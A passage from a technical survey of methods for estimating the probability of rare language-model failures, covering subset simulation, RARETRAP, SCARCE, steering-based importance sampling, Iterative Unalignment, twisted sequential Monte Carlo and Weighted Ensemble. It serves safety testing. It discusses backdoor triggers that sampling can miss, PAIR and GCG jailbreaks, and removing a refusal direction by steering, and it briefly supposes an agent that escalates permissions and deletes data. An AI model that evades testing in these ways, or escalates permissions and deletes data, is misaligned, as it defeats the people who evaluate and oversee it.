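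5. Repeat from step 2 until at least a tenth of the population consists of actual failures.
6. After k levels, report 0.1ᵏ times the fraction of the final population that fails.

If the tokens are independent, a simple walk for step 4 redraws one or more tokens from D and runs the model on the new prompt. If the score still clears the level, the walk accepts the new prompt. Otherwise, it keeps the old prompt and counts it again. Redrawing alone would leave the prompts distributed as in D, and the rejections restrict that distribution to prompts that clear the level. The seeds already roughly follow this restricted distribution because they are the members of the previous population that cleared the new level, so the walk needs little time to converge.

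Every prompt in a population counts equally, so there are no importance weights for a hundred irrelevant token positions to make uneven. The method also avoids a difficulty of MHIS, whose walk samples from a distribution with an unknown normalising constant. Here the corresponding constant is the total probability above the current level, which the running product estimates.

### Cost and error

Suppose the true probability is 10⁻⁹ and N is 1,000. The algorithm needs eight levels, after which about a tenth of the population fails. The first population takes 1,000 model runs and each later one takes 900, because the seeds already have scores. The total is 1,000 + 8 × 900 = 8,200 runs. A probability of 10⁻¹⁸ would take 16,300 runs, about twice as many, while plain sampling would need a billion times as many runs as it does for 10⁻⁹.

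Each of the nine factors is a fraction of about 0.1 measured on 1,000 prompts. If the prompts were independent, each factor's squared relative error would be 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009. These would add up to 0.081 over the nine factors, giving their product a relative error of about 28%. Plain sampling would need about 12 billion runs to match that error.

The prompts aren't independent, because the nine steps from a seed resemble the seed and each other. The usual correction multiplies the variance of each conditional factor by 1 + γ, where γ measures the correlation along the walks. *Rare Event Simulation* puts γ at about 3 for well-tuned walks, which raises the error to about 55% before allowing for correlation between levels. In a test problem with 1,000 input dimensions and a true probability of 1.27 × 10⁻¹⁰, *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* found a relative error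 of 74% with 3,000 samples per level, over four times what independent samples would give. An estimate within a factor of two or three is still very useful when the alternative is a count of zero failures.

Keeping a tenth of the samples at each level balances the number of levels against the number of samples each one needs. A smaller share means fewer levels, but each needs more samples to locate its threshold, and if the share is no larger than p, the method reduces to plain sampling. Au and Beck found that 0.1 worked well, and later analyses confirmed that it is close to the best choice.

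Step size also matters, because steps that are too small or too large produce highly correlated samples. Small changes keep the prompt near its seed, while large changes often produce prompts that fall below the level, so the walk rejects them and stays where it is. The standard advice for engineering problems is to tune the step size until the walk accepts 30% to 50% of proposed steps.

### The three-token example with a helpful score

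In the three-token example, let the score be the number of trigger tokens in their correct places, from 0 to 3. This gives three factors:

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| At least one token matches | 3 × 10⁻³ |
| At least two match, given that one does | 1 × 10⁻³ |
| All three match, given that two do | 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ |

The product is 10⁻⁹, the correct value. The tester has to set these levels by hand, because the rule that sets each level from the best tenth of prompts fails here. In a population of 1,000, about 997 prompts match no token, so the hundredth-best score is zero. Every prompt reaches that score, so the level never rises.

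With levels at 1, 2 and 3, finding about 100 successes for each factor takes 33,000, 100,000 and 300,000 runs respectively. If the samples are independent, these roughly 430,000 runs give an estimate with an error of about 17%. Correlation between samples might mean a few times as many runs are needed, but plain sampling would need 33 billion for the same error.

The number of runs saved depends on the score. A finer score that rose smoothly towards the trigger would reduce the total to the 8,200 runs calculated above. If the score only showed whether the model had failed, there would be a single factor of 10⁻⁹, and the method would be the same as plain sampling. Counting matched tokens also requires knowing the trigger already. A real tester has to hope that something measurable, such as a logit, rises with the number of matches, and a backdoor need not produce such a rise.

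A score that works well for one trigger can also make the estimate miss another. Suppose the model again has two triggers with no token in common, so the true probability is 2 × 10⁻⁹. The score still measures closeness to the first trigger, except that any failing prompt scores 3. Among prompts that score at least 2, the two triggers are equally common, so half the failures in the last step should come from the second. In practice the walks never reach it, just as MHIS can get stuck on one of two phrases. The estimate comes out near 10⁻⁹, and repeated runs will give similar values, so their spread won't reveal the error.

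Helal and Elvira (2025) raise the same concern in *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* about engineered systems that can fail in several ways, particularly for a variant that moves a single proposal towards the best sample found so far. According to OpenTURNS, subset simulation also doesn't converge to the true probability for some shapes of the failure region, so analysts should use whatever they know about the system.

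### First uses on neural networks

*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) applied multilevel splitting to neural networks, apparently for the first time. It offered splitting as an alternative to formal verification, which tries to prove that no input in some region breaks a stated rule. Such a proof is usually infeasible for large networks, and finding a single counterexample doesn't show how common counterexamples are. The paper chose splitting over the cross-entropy method, which relies on importance sampling, because importance sampling works poorly when inputs have many dimensions.

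For an image classifier, D was a uniform distribution over small changes to one picture. The score was the highest logit among the wrong labels minus the logit of the original label, so the classifier changes its answer when the score reaches zero. This score is close to ideal because it is continuous, always available, and directly tied to the failure.

The most informative test used a small network that judges whether two cars will collide. Formal methods had already shown that the network can break 172 of the test's 500 rules but not the other 328. Splitting found violations of all 172 and none of the other 328. Plain sampling with 10 billion inputs per rule missed the eight rarest violations. On the rules where plain sampling gave reliable figures, the two methods agreed, and splitting took about 3 seconds per rule, compared with 3 minutes for plain sampling.

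These runs were quick only because the network was tiny. At each level, Webb and colleagues took 1,000 MCMC steps for each of 10,000 samples, which required ten million network evaluations. Larger inputs needed more steps for the same accuracy. Their results also agreed with plain sampling on an image classifier with two million parameters, using 300 samples per level, but running a language model takes vastly more compute than one of these evaluations.

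If there are no failures to find, the levels rise slowly forever and the running product shrinks towards zero. Webb and colleagues' version therefore stops and reports zero once the product falls below a chosen minimum, which was e⁻²⁵⁰ (about 10⁻¹⁰⁹) in one experiment. A reported zero means that the algorithm's own estimate would have been below the minimum, but it does not bound the true probability, because a walk stuck in the wrong region produces the same result. They caution that the method may suit deliberate attacks poorly, since the inputs an attacker wants may have a probability under D that is below the minimum or exactly zero.

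### From random numbers to prompts

Text can't be changed in small steps the way an image's pixels can, because replacing a single token can change the whole meaning of a prompt. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, address this with RARETRAP, a system that moves through a space of numbers and converts each point into a prompt.

RARETRAP starts by drawing 200 independent numbers from a standard Gaussian distribution. For each of 40 token positions, a different fixed random rotation turns these numbers into a point in the embedding space of a small "surrogate" model, where that model represents each token as a list of numbers. RARETRAP stretches the points to match the spread of the surrogate's real tokens, replaces each point with the nearest token, and sends the resulting text to the model under test. Everything after the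 Gaussian draw is deterministic, so the input distribution is fully explicit. RARETRAP needs only the tested model's responses, so it can test a commercial model through an interface.

The resulting prompts are short strings of gibberish in mixed scripts. Eshra and colleagues state that their probabilities are for comparing models under a common distribution, not for forecasting how often real users will see a failure.

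They scored two kinds of runaway output. One score is the length of the response, with failure at 20,000 tokens. The other measures repetition as 1 minus the product of the fractions of two-, three- and four-token sequences that are distinct, with failure at 0.99. In both cases failure is defined as a high score, so there is little risk that a search for higher scores will target the wrong thing.

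RARETRAP first runs 200 prompts, and if at least 20 fail, it reports the plain-sampling estimate and stops. Otherwise it continues to 1,000 prompts, keeps the best 100, and slightly changes their underlying numbers to produce 900 more per level. In the main tests, it reached the target event in all 40 combinations of open-weight model, surrogate and behaviour, and the first 200 prompts were enough in 16 of them. With prompts from the surrogate Qwen3-0.6B, the chance of an overlong response ranged from 0.13% for NVIDIA's Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 100% (all 200 prompts) for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning.

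Eshra and colleagues also tested two commercial models on length, varying how much each model reasoned before answering. The last column gives the expected number of failures from plain sampling with the same number of runs.

| Model and reasoning effort | Token limit | Estimated probability | Runs | Expected failures with plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 20,000 | 1.31 × 10⁻² | 1,900 | 25 |
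| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 20,000 | 3.35 × 10⁻⁴ | 3,700 | 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, medium | 6,000 | 2.33 × 10⁻⁴ | 3,700 | 0.9 |

Subset simulation was little or no better than plain sampling on GPT-5.4. With 25 failures, plain sampling would have a relative error of 20%, about what the subset estimate should have if γ is 3. Subset simulation did help on Claude Sonnet 4.6, where plain sampling would need roughly 30,000 runs to match its error of about 30%.

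In nearly all of the GPT-5.4 responses that hit the limit, hidden reasoning used up the whole budget and the user would have received no text. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the random prompts. Assuming blocked prompts can't produce long responses, the rate at high effort among prompts that got through was about 1.2 × 10⁻³, nearly four times the figure in the table. So part of the 40-fold gap between the two models comes from the filter and the different effort settings.

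The commercial models also sampled their outputs at random, whereas the open-weight models always took the top-scoring token. The estimates in the table are therefore averages over both prompts and outputs. The method still works if the algorithm stores each response with its prompt. But a prompt can survive to the next level because of one unlucky response, and its neighbours may then be no more likely to cause a failure than any other prompt.

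### How far to trust the RARETRAP figures

Eshra and colleagues ran RARETRAP five times in each of four settings and compared it with plain sampling. In every setting, RARETRAP's average estimate fell within plain sampling's 95% interval. This check is possible only for fairly common failures, and they claim accuracy only within the range it covers.

Their own results give another indication of the error. They repeated some tests with higher length limits, which can only make failures rarer if the input distribution stays fixed. Yet the estimate for NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano-9B rose from 0.93% at 20,000 tokens to 1.5% at 100,000, and the estimate for Qwen3-14B rose from 0.39% to 0.76% when they raised the limit to 32,768. Either the two estimates for each model are together off by nearly a factor of two, or the runs used different random rotations and therefore slightly different input distributions.

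The choice of surrogate made a much larger difference. Nemotron-Nano-9B exceeded 20,000 tokens on 54.5% of prompts built from its own embeddings but on only 0.93% of those built from Qwen3-0.6B's. Repetition rates also changed by nearly two orders of magnitude, and no surrogate consistently gave the higher figure. Sampling error can't explain these differences. The tests used the same model weights and differed only in D.

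Tied scores also caused problems, as in the three-token example. Ties occur because many sets of 200 numbers lead to the same prompt, and different prompts can produce responses of equal length. When Eshra and colleagues cut the 200 numbers to 100 for Qwen3-14B, with prompts built from its own embeddings, the first two levels were both 275 tokens. The run took 5,500 evaluations, and they reported no probability for it. They acknowledge that ties can bias the estimate and that RARETRAP doesn't correct for them.

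The last step of a run often accounts for most of the increase in response length. In one Qwen3-14B test, the levels were 330 tokens, then 562, then 20,000. Responses that failed to stop usually ran to the token limit, so few had intermediate lengths. In one example, Qwen3.5-9B wrote a sensible request for clarification, labelled it final, and then revised and relabelled it until it reached the limit. The search succeeded because moderately long responses happened to lie near endless ones, and because endless ones weren't very rare. A behaviour that appears just as abruptly but has a probability of 10⁻⁹, with nothing unusual near it, would be far harder to find.

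### Learning a score for jailbreaks

Most harmful behaviours have no ready-made score like response length. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, try to learn one from examples.

The method uses a neural network's internal state to convert labelled failures and labelled normal cases into lists of numbers, then defines a score, called a ruler, that measures how far a new case lies towards the failures. One ruler measures position along the line from the average normal case to the average failure. Another, called PC1, measures position along the direction in which the cases vary most. Subset simulation then runs as usual, with levels defined by the ruler.

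For jailbreaks, the model under test was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A second model attacked it with PAIR, a method that rewrites a harmful request over several turns until the attack succeeds or stops. A third model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, judged the responses, counting one as a jailbreak if it put the probability that the response was unsafe above 0.8. The rulers used this judge's internal state. The data covered 2,016 requests, about half of them harmful, with 20 turns of attack on each.

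Wang and colleagues then imagined a population of users in which a fraction η are attackers and the rest are harmless. They set the overall probability of a jailbreak equal to η times the attack's success rate. For η = 0.001 and success rates of 5% to 25%, this probability is between 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 2.5 × 10⁻⁴.

A high score on the ruler isn't the same as a jailbreak, so the estimate needs a correction. Write A for the event that the score exceeds some threshold and T for a true jailbreak. *Precision* is the share of A that is also T, and *recall* is the share of T that is also A. The probability that both happen is Pr[A] × precision, and it is also Pr[T] × recall. Setting these equal gives

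Pr[T] = Pr[A] × precision / recall.

For example, if half of the high-scoring responses are jailbreaks and a quarter of jailbreaks score high, the true jailbreak rate is twice the rate of high scores. Subset simulation estimates Pr[A], the rate of high scores, and the labelled data give the two fractions.

The best ruler was PC1, with its threshold set at the 75th percentile of the failures' scores. Its estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average, for values of η from 0.001 to 0.1. The reference values were uncertain by about ±28%, so Wang and colleagues describe the estimates as agreeing with them within that uncertainty.

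The agreement is too close to be independent confirmation. If 28% is the half-width of a 95% interval, even a perfect estimator would differ from the references by about 11% on average. The 2.6% gap suggests the estimates and references share much of their random error, probably because both depend on the same labelled attacks. The result shows that the calculation is consistent with its data, but it is much weaker evidence of accuracy on new data.

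The jailbreaks are also rare only because the attack's success rate is multiplied by η. A tester who accepts that formula can estimate the success rate by plain sampling and multiply it by η, which is how Wang and colleagues obtained their reference values. If the success rate is 10%, about 900 attacks give a relative error of 10%. Subset simulation offers no advantage here, though the experiment is still a reasonable test of whether a learned score can supply usable levels.

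The results on that question are mixed. The line between the two averages did almost as well as PC1, with an error of 2.8%. A ruler based on distance from the cluster of failures, which had been among the best on handwritten digits, was off by 57%. Logistic regression, a standard method for separating two groups, was off by 115%, even though it separated the labelled groups better than any other ruler by one common measure.

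Harmless users explain this, because when η is 0.001 they outnumber attackers by 999 to 1. The estimate doubles if a harmless user is even a thousandth as likely as an attacker to exceed the threshold. A good ruler therefore has to keep harmless users below the threshold, not just separate the groups well on average. Larger samples didn't make up for a poor ruler. The estimate from the distance-based ruler stayed about 30% too low as the population grew from 20,000 to 500,000.

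The correction didn't carry over to new kinds of attack. Wang and colleagues tried the same PC1 ruler on jailbreaks in the style of Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the technique from which MHIS borrows its token swaps. With the original precision and recall, the estimate was 42% too low. After they measured both again on the new attacks, the error fell to 2.9%. The ruler therefore still worked, but a tester needs labelled examples of the new attack succeeding to redo the correction.

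SCARCE did better against conventional subset simulation on handwritten digits, where the failure was a classifier changing its answer after small changes to the image. The average failure probability was 0.40%. The learned rulers gave 0.40%, with 400 to 500 times less error than the conventional version, which gave 0.96%. Wang and colleagues blame the conventional version's badly chosen threshold, so the comparison may say more about that threshold than about subset simulation. The learned rulers also used about 660,000 to 715,000 runs per image, not far below the million that plain sampling took to produce the reference. (They also prove a bound on how far the running estimate can overshoot, but it is loose.)

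Neither RARETRAP nor SCARCE has been tested on a planted backdoor. RARETRAP could search for one only if some measurable property of the responses changed gradually as prompts approached the trigger. SCARCE needs labelled failures to build its ruler, and a tester who has an example of a backdoor firing has already found the trigger.

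## Rare outputs from a fixed prompt

The methods so far sample many different prompts. A second group of methods keeps one prompt fixed and estimates the fixed-prompt probability r, which is how often random token sampling leads to a failure on that prompt.

r measures how reliably a trigger in the prompt causes a failure. If the triple in the three-token example caused a failure on only one run in a thousand, the overall probability of failure would drop from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹². But r gives almost no information about triggers that aren't in the prompt.

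This is true even of methods that alter the model, as two of those below do. An altered model might show the backdoored behaviour with no trigger present. The importance weights would then shrink its contribution to almost nothing, and they would be right to, because the original model almost never behaves that way on that prompt. (Somebody who read the altered model's outputs might still learn that the behaviour exists, but the estimate wouldn't reveal it.)

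Fixed-prompt methods are better suited to failures that need no trigger, such as harmful answers to a request that the model nearly always refuses, which users may still get by asking again. In Angell and colleagues' test of 313 harmful requests, taking 10,000 samples per request instead of one top-scoring answer raised the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer from 1.6% to 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 1.6% to 63.9% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 1.0% to 27.1% for Phi-4, and from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B. With one answer per request, the four models differ by at most four requests, which is too little to rank them reliably.

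The judge's mistakes also add up over 10,000 samples. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would mark 63% of requests as having produced a harmful answer even if every answer were safe. Angell and colleagues used a small model fine-tuned for judging and acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. Olmo's 17.9% suggests the false-alarm rate was well below one in 10,000, at least on that model's answers. Still, the 74.0% could include some false alarms.

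### A steered copy of the model

Sampling 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of computing. To reduce it, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling with an unsafe version of the same model as the proposal. The importance weight of an output y is a product with one ratio per token:

w(y) = [ p(y₁)/q(y₁) ] × [ p(y₂)/q(y₂) ] × … × [ p(yₙ)/q(yₙ) ].

Here p and q are the probabilities that the original and unsafe models, respectively, assign to each token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Both models compute these probabilities anyway, so the weight can be calculated exactly.

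As with long prompts, small mismatches multiply. If each ratio has a variance of 0.01 and the ratios are independent, the average squared weight after 500 tokens is 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145. The unsafe model therefore has to fail often while staying very close to the original model on almost every token.

Angell and colleagues make the model unsafe by *steering*, which means changing its internal activations while it runs. They average the activations over 128 harmful requests and over 128 harmless ones. The difference between the two averages is a direction associated with refusing. As the model writes, they remove part of each activation's component along that direction. Removing more makes harmful answers more common but also makes the weights more uneven.

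Two adjustments limit the weights. The first is to draw each token from a blend of the two models, with a share α from the original, so that no token's ratio can exceed 1/α. The second is to use the blend for only the first few tokens and the original model for the rest, so that every ratio after the switch is exactly 1. With α at 0.5 and a switch after ten tokens, no weight can exceed 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Without the switch, the limit for a 500-token answer would be 2⁵⁰⁰, which is too large to be useful. (Hesterberg's method gives a much tighter limit because it chooses between the two distributions once per sample, not once per token.) Switching early should work well if the opening words largely determine whether the model refuses.

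That leaves the steering strength, the switching point, and α to choose. Angell and colleagues generate answers to a tenth of the requests under randomly chosen settings, then use the cross-entropy method to pick the combination that best matches the weighted failures. They use that combination for every request.

The estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. According to Angell and colleagues, 500 samples are enough for probabilities around 10⁻⁴. They got similar reductions for two milder faults, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination, using 20 leading questions for each. The advantage over plain sampling was larger for sycophancy, the rarer of the two.

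However, the comparison is weak for rare harmful answers, because the reference values came from 10,000 plain samples. In that many samples, a harmful answer with probability 10⁻⁴ appears once on average. Even a reference of 10⁻³ is based on ten harmful answers, which gives a 95% interval from about 0.5 × 10⁻³ to 1.8 × 10⁻³. Angell and colleagues also left out requests whose reference was zero, which biases the remaining references upwards. A request with r = 10⁻⁵ has about a 10% chance of producing a harmful answer in the reference run, and if it does, its reference is at least ten times too high.

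Some estimates are far too low to check against the references. For a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimate was 5.0 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4 and 0.0 for Qwen2.5-7B. The worst of 25 rewordings raised them to 1.5 × 10⁻³ and 0.14. Phi-4's low estimate could mean that it is extremely safe on the original wording, or that the steered model mostly produced harmful answers Phi-4 would never write and missed the ones Phi-4 might write.

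The method needs access to the model's weights, and Angell and colleagues tested it only on single answers from models that don't reason before answering. They describe extending it to conversations by multiplying the importance weights from successive turns, but a tester would also need a realistic simulated user.

### Training a proposal before any failure appears

Steering requires examples of the behaviour, or at least of requests that provoke it, and tuning the settings requires actual failures. Yang and colleagues developed *Iterative Unalignment*, published in September 2026, for failures that nobody has observed. It uses gradient descent to slightly alter the weights of a copy of the model, and uses that copy as the proposal.

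A yes-or-no check can't guide training while every output gets the same "no", so Yang and colleagues use the check to define the event and guide training with a differentiable stand-in, which they call a surrogate. For the event "the output contains the token *connect*", the surrogate is the log-probability that the model gives to *connect*, averaged over positions. This number changes with the weights even if the token never appears.

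Training the proposal on the surrogate alone would make it write the easiest failures over and over. The method therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original model:

1. Draw 128 outputs from the current proposal.
2. At every position in each output, compare the proposal's probabilities for the next token with the original model's. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, added up over the positions.
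3. Adjust the weights to raise the surrogate minus λ times the penalty.
4. Raise λ if the importance weights are more uneven than a chosen target, and lower it if they are more even. Once a tenth of the outputs show the event, use only the weights of those outputs for this.
5. After 300 rounds, freeze the proposal, draw fresh outputs from it, and compute the weighted estimate as usual.

The penalty in step 2 is largest for outputs to which the proposal gives too much probability, and these appear in a batch of 128 outputs. The variance of the weights is a more obvious penalty, but it depends mostly on rare, heavily weighted failures that a batch of this size usually misses. The strength of the penalty, λ, still has to be set carefully. In a test with λ held fixed, a low value let the proposal collapse onto a few outputs and gave estimates that were far too low, while a high value left too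 few failures to count.

### What the token benchmark showed

Yang and colleagues tested the method on 319 events, using GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma-2. Most of the events were the appearance of a particular token in the continuation of "Once upon a time". These events have little to do with safety, but their true probabilities are easy to measure. For any ordinary run, one can add up the probabilities the model gave the token at each position until it first appears. On average, this sum equals the true probability, and every run contributes to the estimate even if the token never appears. With about a million runs, the estimate had a relative error of 0.74% for a token with a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹. Counting occurrences would have found none in most batches of that size.

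The table compares Iterative Unalignment with plain sampling on GPT-2 Small when 95% of estimates must fall within a factor of ten of the true value. The first row is an average over ten tokens.

| Event | Probability | Reduction in outputs needed | Reduction in computing time, including training |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rare token, in 50 tokens of output | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 84,000-fold | 950-fold |
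| "the", "was", "connect" in that order, in 10 tokens | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2,090-fold | 35-fold |
| The same three words in any order, in 10 tokens | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 196-fold | 11-fold |
| "the", "was", "people" in that order, in 10 tokens | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 113-fold | 0.4-fold (slower) |

For single tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, the average saving in computing time exceeded 800-fold at every output length and accuracy level in the main comparison. Most of the method's computing time goes to training, which takes as long as generating about 46,000 ordinary outputs. Plain sampling needs roughly 3/r outputs to meet the factor-of-ten standard, so the method saves time only when r is below about 6 × 10⁻⁵. Most of the harmful answers that Angell and colleagues studied were either more common than that or too rare for their references to measure.

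The savings were much smaller for combinations of words. When the three words can come in any order, the proposal has to cover all six orderings in roughly the right proportions, but training tends to favour some of them. Most real failures can probably happen in far more than six ways, so the combination results seem a better guide to them than the 800-fold figure. Estimation was also harder for the larger model. For ten-token outputs, Gemma-2 needed about 1,400 outputs per estimate, compared with about 350 for GPT-2 Small.

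With 128 outputs per estimate, the 95th-percentile error for tokens rarer than 10⁻⁷ was still about a factor of 15. The benchmark tests the method but isn't an example of where anyone should use it, because the technique behind the reference values works far better on these events. If that technique's error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, as usual, it would need about 1,100 ordinary runs and no training to estimate the probability of the 4 × 10⁻⁹ token to within about 23%. Yang and colleagues deliberately left it out of the comparison because it requires knowing exactly which token completes the event.

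Whether the method works on real failures depends mostly on the surrogate. Yang and colleagues discuss an agent that gains elevated permissions and then issues a destructive delete command. A surrogate for the whole sequence would be hard to write, but a simpler one could reward the delete command alone, since the failure can't happen without it. Many of the proposal's outputs would then contain a delete command that fails for lack of permissions. These outputs count as zero, so they waste samples but don't bias the estimate.

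A surrogate that leaves out some of the ways to fail is more dangerous. If the agent could also destroy the data by overwriting it, training on the delete command might make overwriting rarer in the proposal than in the original model. The estimate would then usually be too low, and you couldn't tell from the sampled weights, as with the second trigger in the importance-sampling example. The penalty can't restore a way to fail that the surrogate leaves out. In a preliminary test, Yang and colleagues used a proposal trained to produce *connect* for events that also allowed other tokens or required additional ones, and errors grew in both directions.

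### Copying promising partial outputs

Both methods compute weights from the whole output, so they finish even the unpromising outputs. *Sequential Monte Carlo* instead generates many outputs in parallel and periodically drops the unpromising ones and copies the promising ones before they are finished. It is a form of splitting in which the levels are positions in the text.

Suppose the pattern in the three-token example is in the output instead of the input. The model fails only if the first three tokens it writes are one particular triple, and it picks each of them with probability 1/1,000. We start 10,000 outputs. After one token, about ten match the triple so far. We discard the others and copy these ten until there are 10,000 again. After the second token, about ten match, and we copy them in the same way. After the third token, about ten complete the triple. The estimate is (10/10,000)³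 = 10⁻⁹, with a relative error of about 55%. It takes 30,000 generated tokens, while plain sampling would need over three billion outputs for the same accuracy.

In practice, nobody knows which partial outputs will lead to a failure. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, train a function to predict it. The *twist* ψ assigns a number to every partial output, and the weight for adding a token is

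[ p(token)/q(token) ] × [ ψ(output with the token) / ψ(output without it) ].

At the last token, the yes-or-no check replaces the twist in the numerator. After each token, the algorithm resamples the outputs in proportion to their weights. It averages the weights at every step, and the estimate is the product of these averages. Along any one output, each twist appears once in a numerator and once in the next denominator, so the twists cancel and only the usual importance weight and the final check remain. The estimate is therefore right on average whatever the twists, and bad twists only make it more variable.

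The ideal twist for a partial output is the probability that it ends in failure if the original model finishes it. If tokens were also drawn according to this twist, every run would return the exact answer. But the ideal twist for an empty output is r itself, so computing it would already solve the problem. Zhao and colleagues learn an approximation by contrasting samples from the target distribution with samples from the current approximation. Yang and colleagues object that, for a yes-or-no event, this training needs examples of failures, and finding them is itself a rare-event problem.

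Zhao and colleagues mainly wanted to steer outputs towards some property and measure how well that works, but their method uses a fact that also matters for rare events. If an estimate of r is right on average, its logarithm is too low on average, so a typical run underestimates r. The average logarithm is therefore a lower bound on log r. They show how to compute a matching upper bound using an exact sample from the target distribution, such as a failing output found by plain sampling. The gap between the two bounds limits how far the sampler can be from the target distribution.

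A poor twist can cancel out the benefit. Yang and colleagues tried an untrained twist that looks two tokens ahead and favours partial outputs where the target token has become more likely. On ten token events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁶, it was on average 0.87 times as efficient as plain sampling. Repeated copying had left only a few distinct openings, so the finished outputs were too similar.

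*Adaptive Multilevel Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo for Rare Events Estimation in Language Models* (Zixuan Liu and three colleagues, August 2026) combines twists with the adaptive levels of multilevel splitting, which Parulekar and Liu also use. The same four researchers and Gustavo Didier then wrote *Weighted Ensemble Sampling*, which instead does not use a learned proposal.

### Weighted Ensemble

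Weighted Ensemble, published in October 2026, is based on a 1996 method for simulating how proteins bind to each other. The original model writes every token, and Weighted Ensemble only sets how many copies of each partial output to continue and tracks the probability each copy represents.

For example, Weighted Ensemble might start 1,000 outputs, each representing 0.001 of the total probability. After a few tokens, it sorts them into two groups, in which 990 look ordinary and ten look as though they might turn toxic. It then draws 500 copies from each group. Each copy from the ordinary group represents 0.99/500 = 0.00198 of the total probability, and each copy from the suspicious group represents 0.01/500 = 0.00002. Half of the computing now goes to the 1% of cases where a failure seems most likely, and the probabilities still add up to one. The method repeats this process every few tokens,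 and its final estimate is the total probability that the failing outputs represent.

Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average however the outputs are grouped, but good groups make it less variable. A toxicity score is of little use for grouping early on, because the first few words of a story rarely contain anything toxic. They therefore group outputs at first by the similarity of the model's internal activations, which can carry some information about how the text will continue, and switch to the toxicity score later.

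Liu and colleagues' most detailed comparison used TinyStories-33M, a very small model that writes children's stories. The target event was a toxic continuation of a story about a girl who finds a huge cabinet. Its reference probability was 1.24 × 10⁻⁵, and each method was allowed 14,336 samples per run. The table gives means and standard deviations over 40 runs. The plain-sampling row and the last column for the two competing methods were calculated from the reference probability, using the formula that Liu and colleagues use for their own method.

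| Method | Mean estimate (× 10⁻⁵) | Standard deviation of one run (× 10⁻⁵) | Efficiency relative to plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling (calculated) | 1.24 | 2.94 | 1 |
| Weighted Ensemble, activations then score | 1.29 | 2.00 | 2.2 |
| Weighted Ensemble, score only | 1.86 | 4.79 | 0.4 |
| Weighted Ensemble, random groups | 2.14 | 7.00 | 0.2 |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.37 | 4.31 | 0.5 |
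| Angell and colleagues' steering method | 1.67 | 3.72 | 0.6 |

Liu and colleagues tried three kinds of activations and report errors of 1% to 4% for the mean over all 40 runs. Single runs had a standard deviation of about 2 × 10⁻⁵, which is larger than the mean itself, so a tester who ran the method once could easily be off by a factor of several. The small errors in the means are also partly due to luck, because the mean of 40 runs has a standard error of about 25%, and the reference, which comes from about 13 toxic stories among a million, is uncertain by 28%.

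Weighted Ensemble's real gain over plain sampling was about twofold for two kinds of activations, and there was none for the third. Both competing methods, as Liu and colleagues ran them, did worse than plain sampling. Weighted Ensemble also returned zero less often. Only 3% to 9% of its runs with activation-based groups did so, while plain sampling with the same budget would return zero about 84% of the time.

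Liu and colleagues also tested harmful requests on larger models, with 1,024 samples per run. Of the three requests they report in most detail for Llama-3.1-8B, two got harmful answers 2.6% and 3.8% of the time. At those rates plain sampling has a relative error of under 20%, and Weighted Ensemble's estimates varied by about the same amount. On the third request, where the rate was 0.25%, Weighted Ensemble's estimates varied less than half as much as plain sampling's would, but this is based on only five runs.

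The best argument for Weighted Ensemble may be that its samples remain useful if a safety team changes its definition of failure partway through a project. Liu and colleagues ran each method for one toxicity threshold, then reused the samples to estimate the probability of exceeding a lower one, which made the event about 6.6 times more common. The estimates from the activation-based versions of Weighted Ensemble were within about 2% of the reference on average. Those from twisted sequential Monte Carlo and the steering method were both about 60% too low, because their samples were concentrated on outputs that counted as failures under the original threshold.

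### A random walk over whole outputs

Dorman and colleagues (February 2026) use finished outputs instead of partial ones, and estimate the whole distribution of a score instead of the probability of a single event. Their method comes from the study of rare molecular changes. It is a Markov chain Monte Carlo walk in which each step cuts an output at a random position and lets the model write a new ending. The walk accepts the new output with probability

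min( 1, exp( b × [ S(new) − S(old) ] ) ),

where S is the score and b is the strength of the bias towards high scores. The model's own probabilities don't appear in the formula. They cancel because the model itself writes the new ending, so the walk already favours likely text. The method therefore needs neither weights nor token probabilities, only the ability to continue a partial output, which some commercial interfaces allow.

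A single biased walk leaves the normalising constant unknown, the same problem MHIS has with prompts. Dorman and colleagues get around this by increasing the bias in ten steps and adding some unbiased outputs. Walks at neighbouring strengths produce many similar outputs, and comparing how often each walk produces them gives the ratio of their constants. The constant for the unbiased outputs is 1, so these ratios determine all the others.

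They applied this method to TinyStories-8M, scoring 100-token continuations of a single prompt about a rhinoceros in two ways. One score was a standard readability formula that estimates the school age needed to understand a text, so a high score is a kind of failure for a model that writes for small children. The other was the log-probability of the output. The walks generated as many tokens as 4.2 million plain samples, but reached scores with densities orders of magnitude lower than plain sampling could measure.

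There is no independent reference for those extreme scores, so Dorman and colleagues compared the results with those from the first half of each walk. For some of the rarest values, the difference was nearly as large as the value itself. They conclude that the estimates are probably of the right order of magnitude, which seems fair for errors this check can detect, but it would miss any type of output that none of the walks reached.

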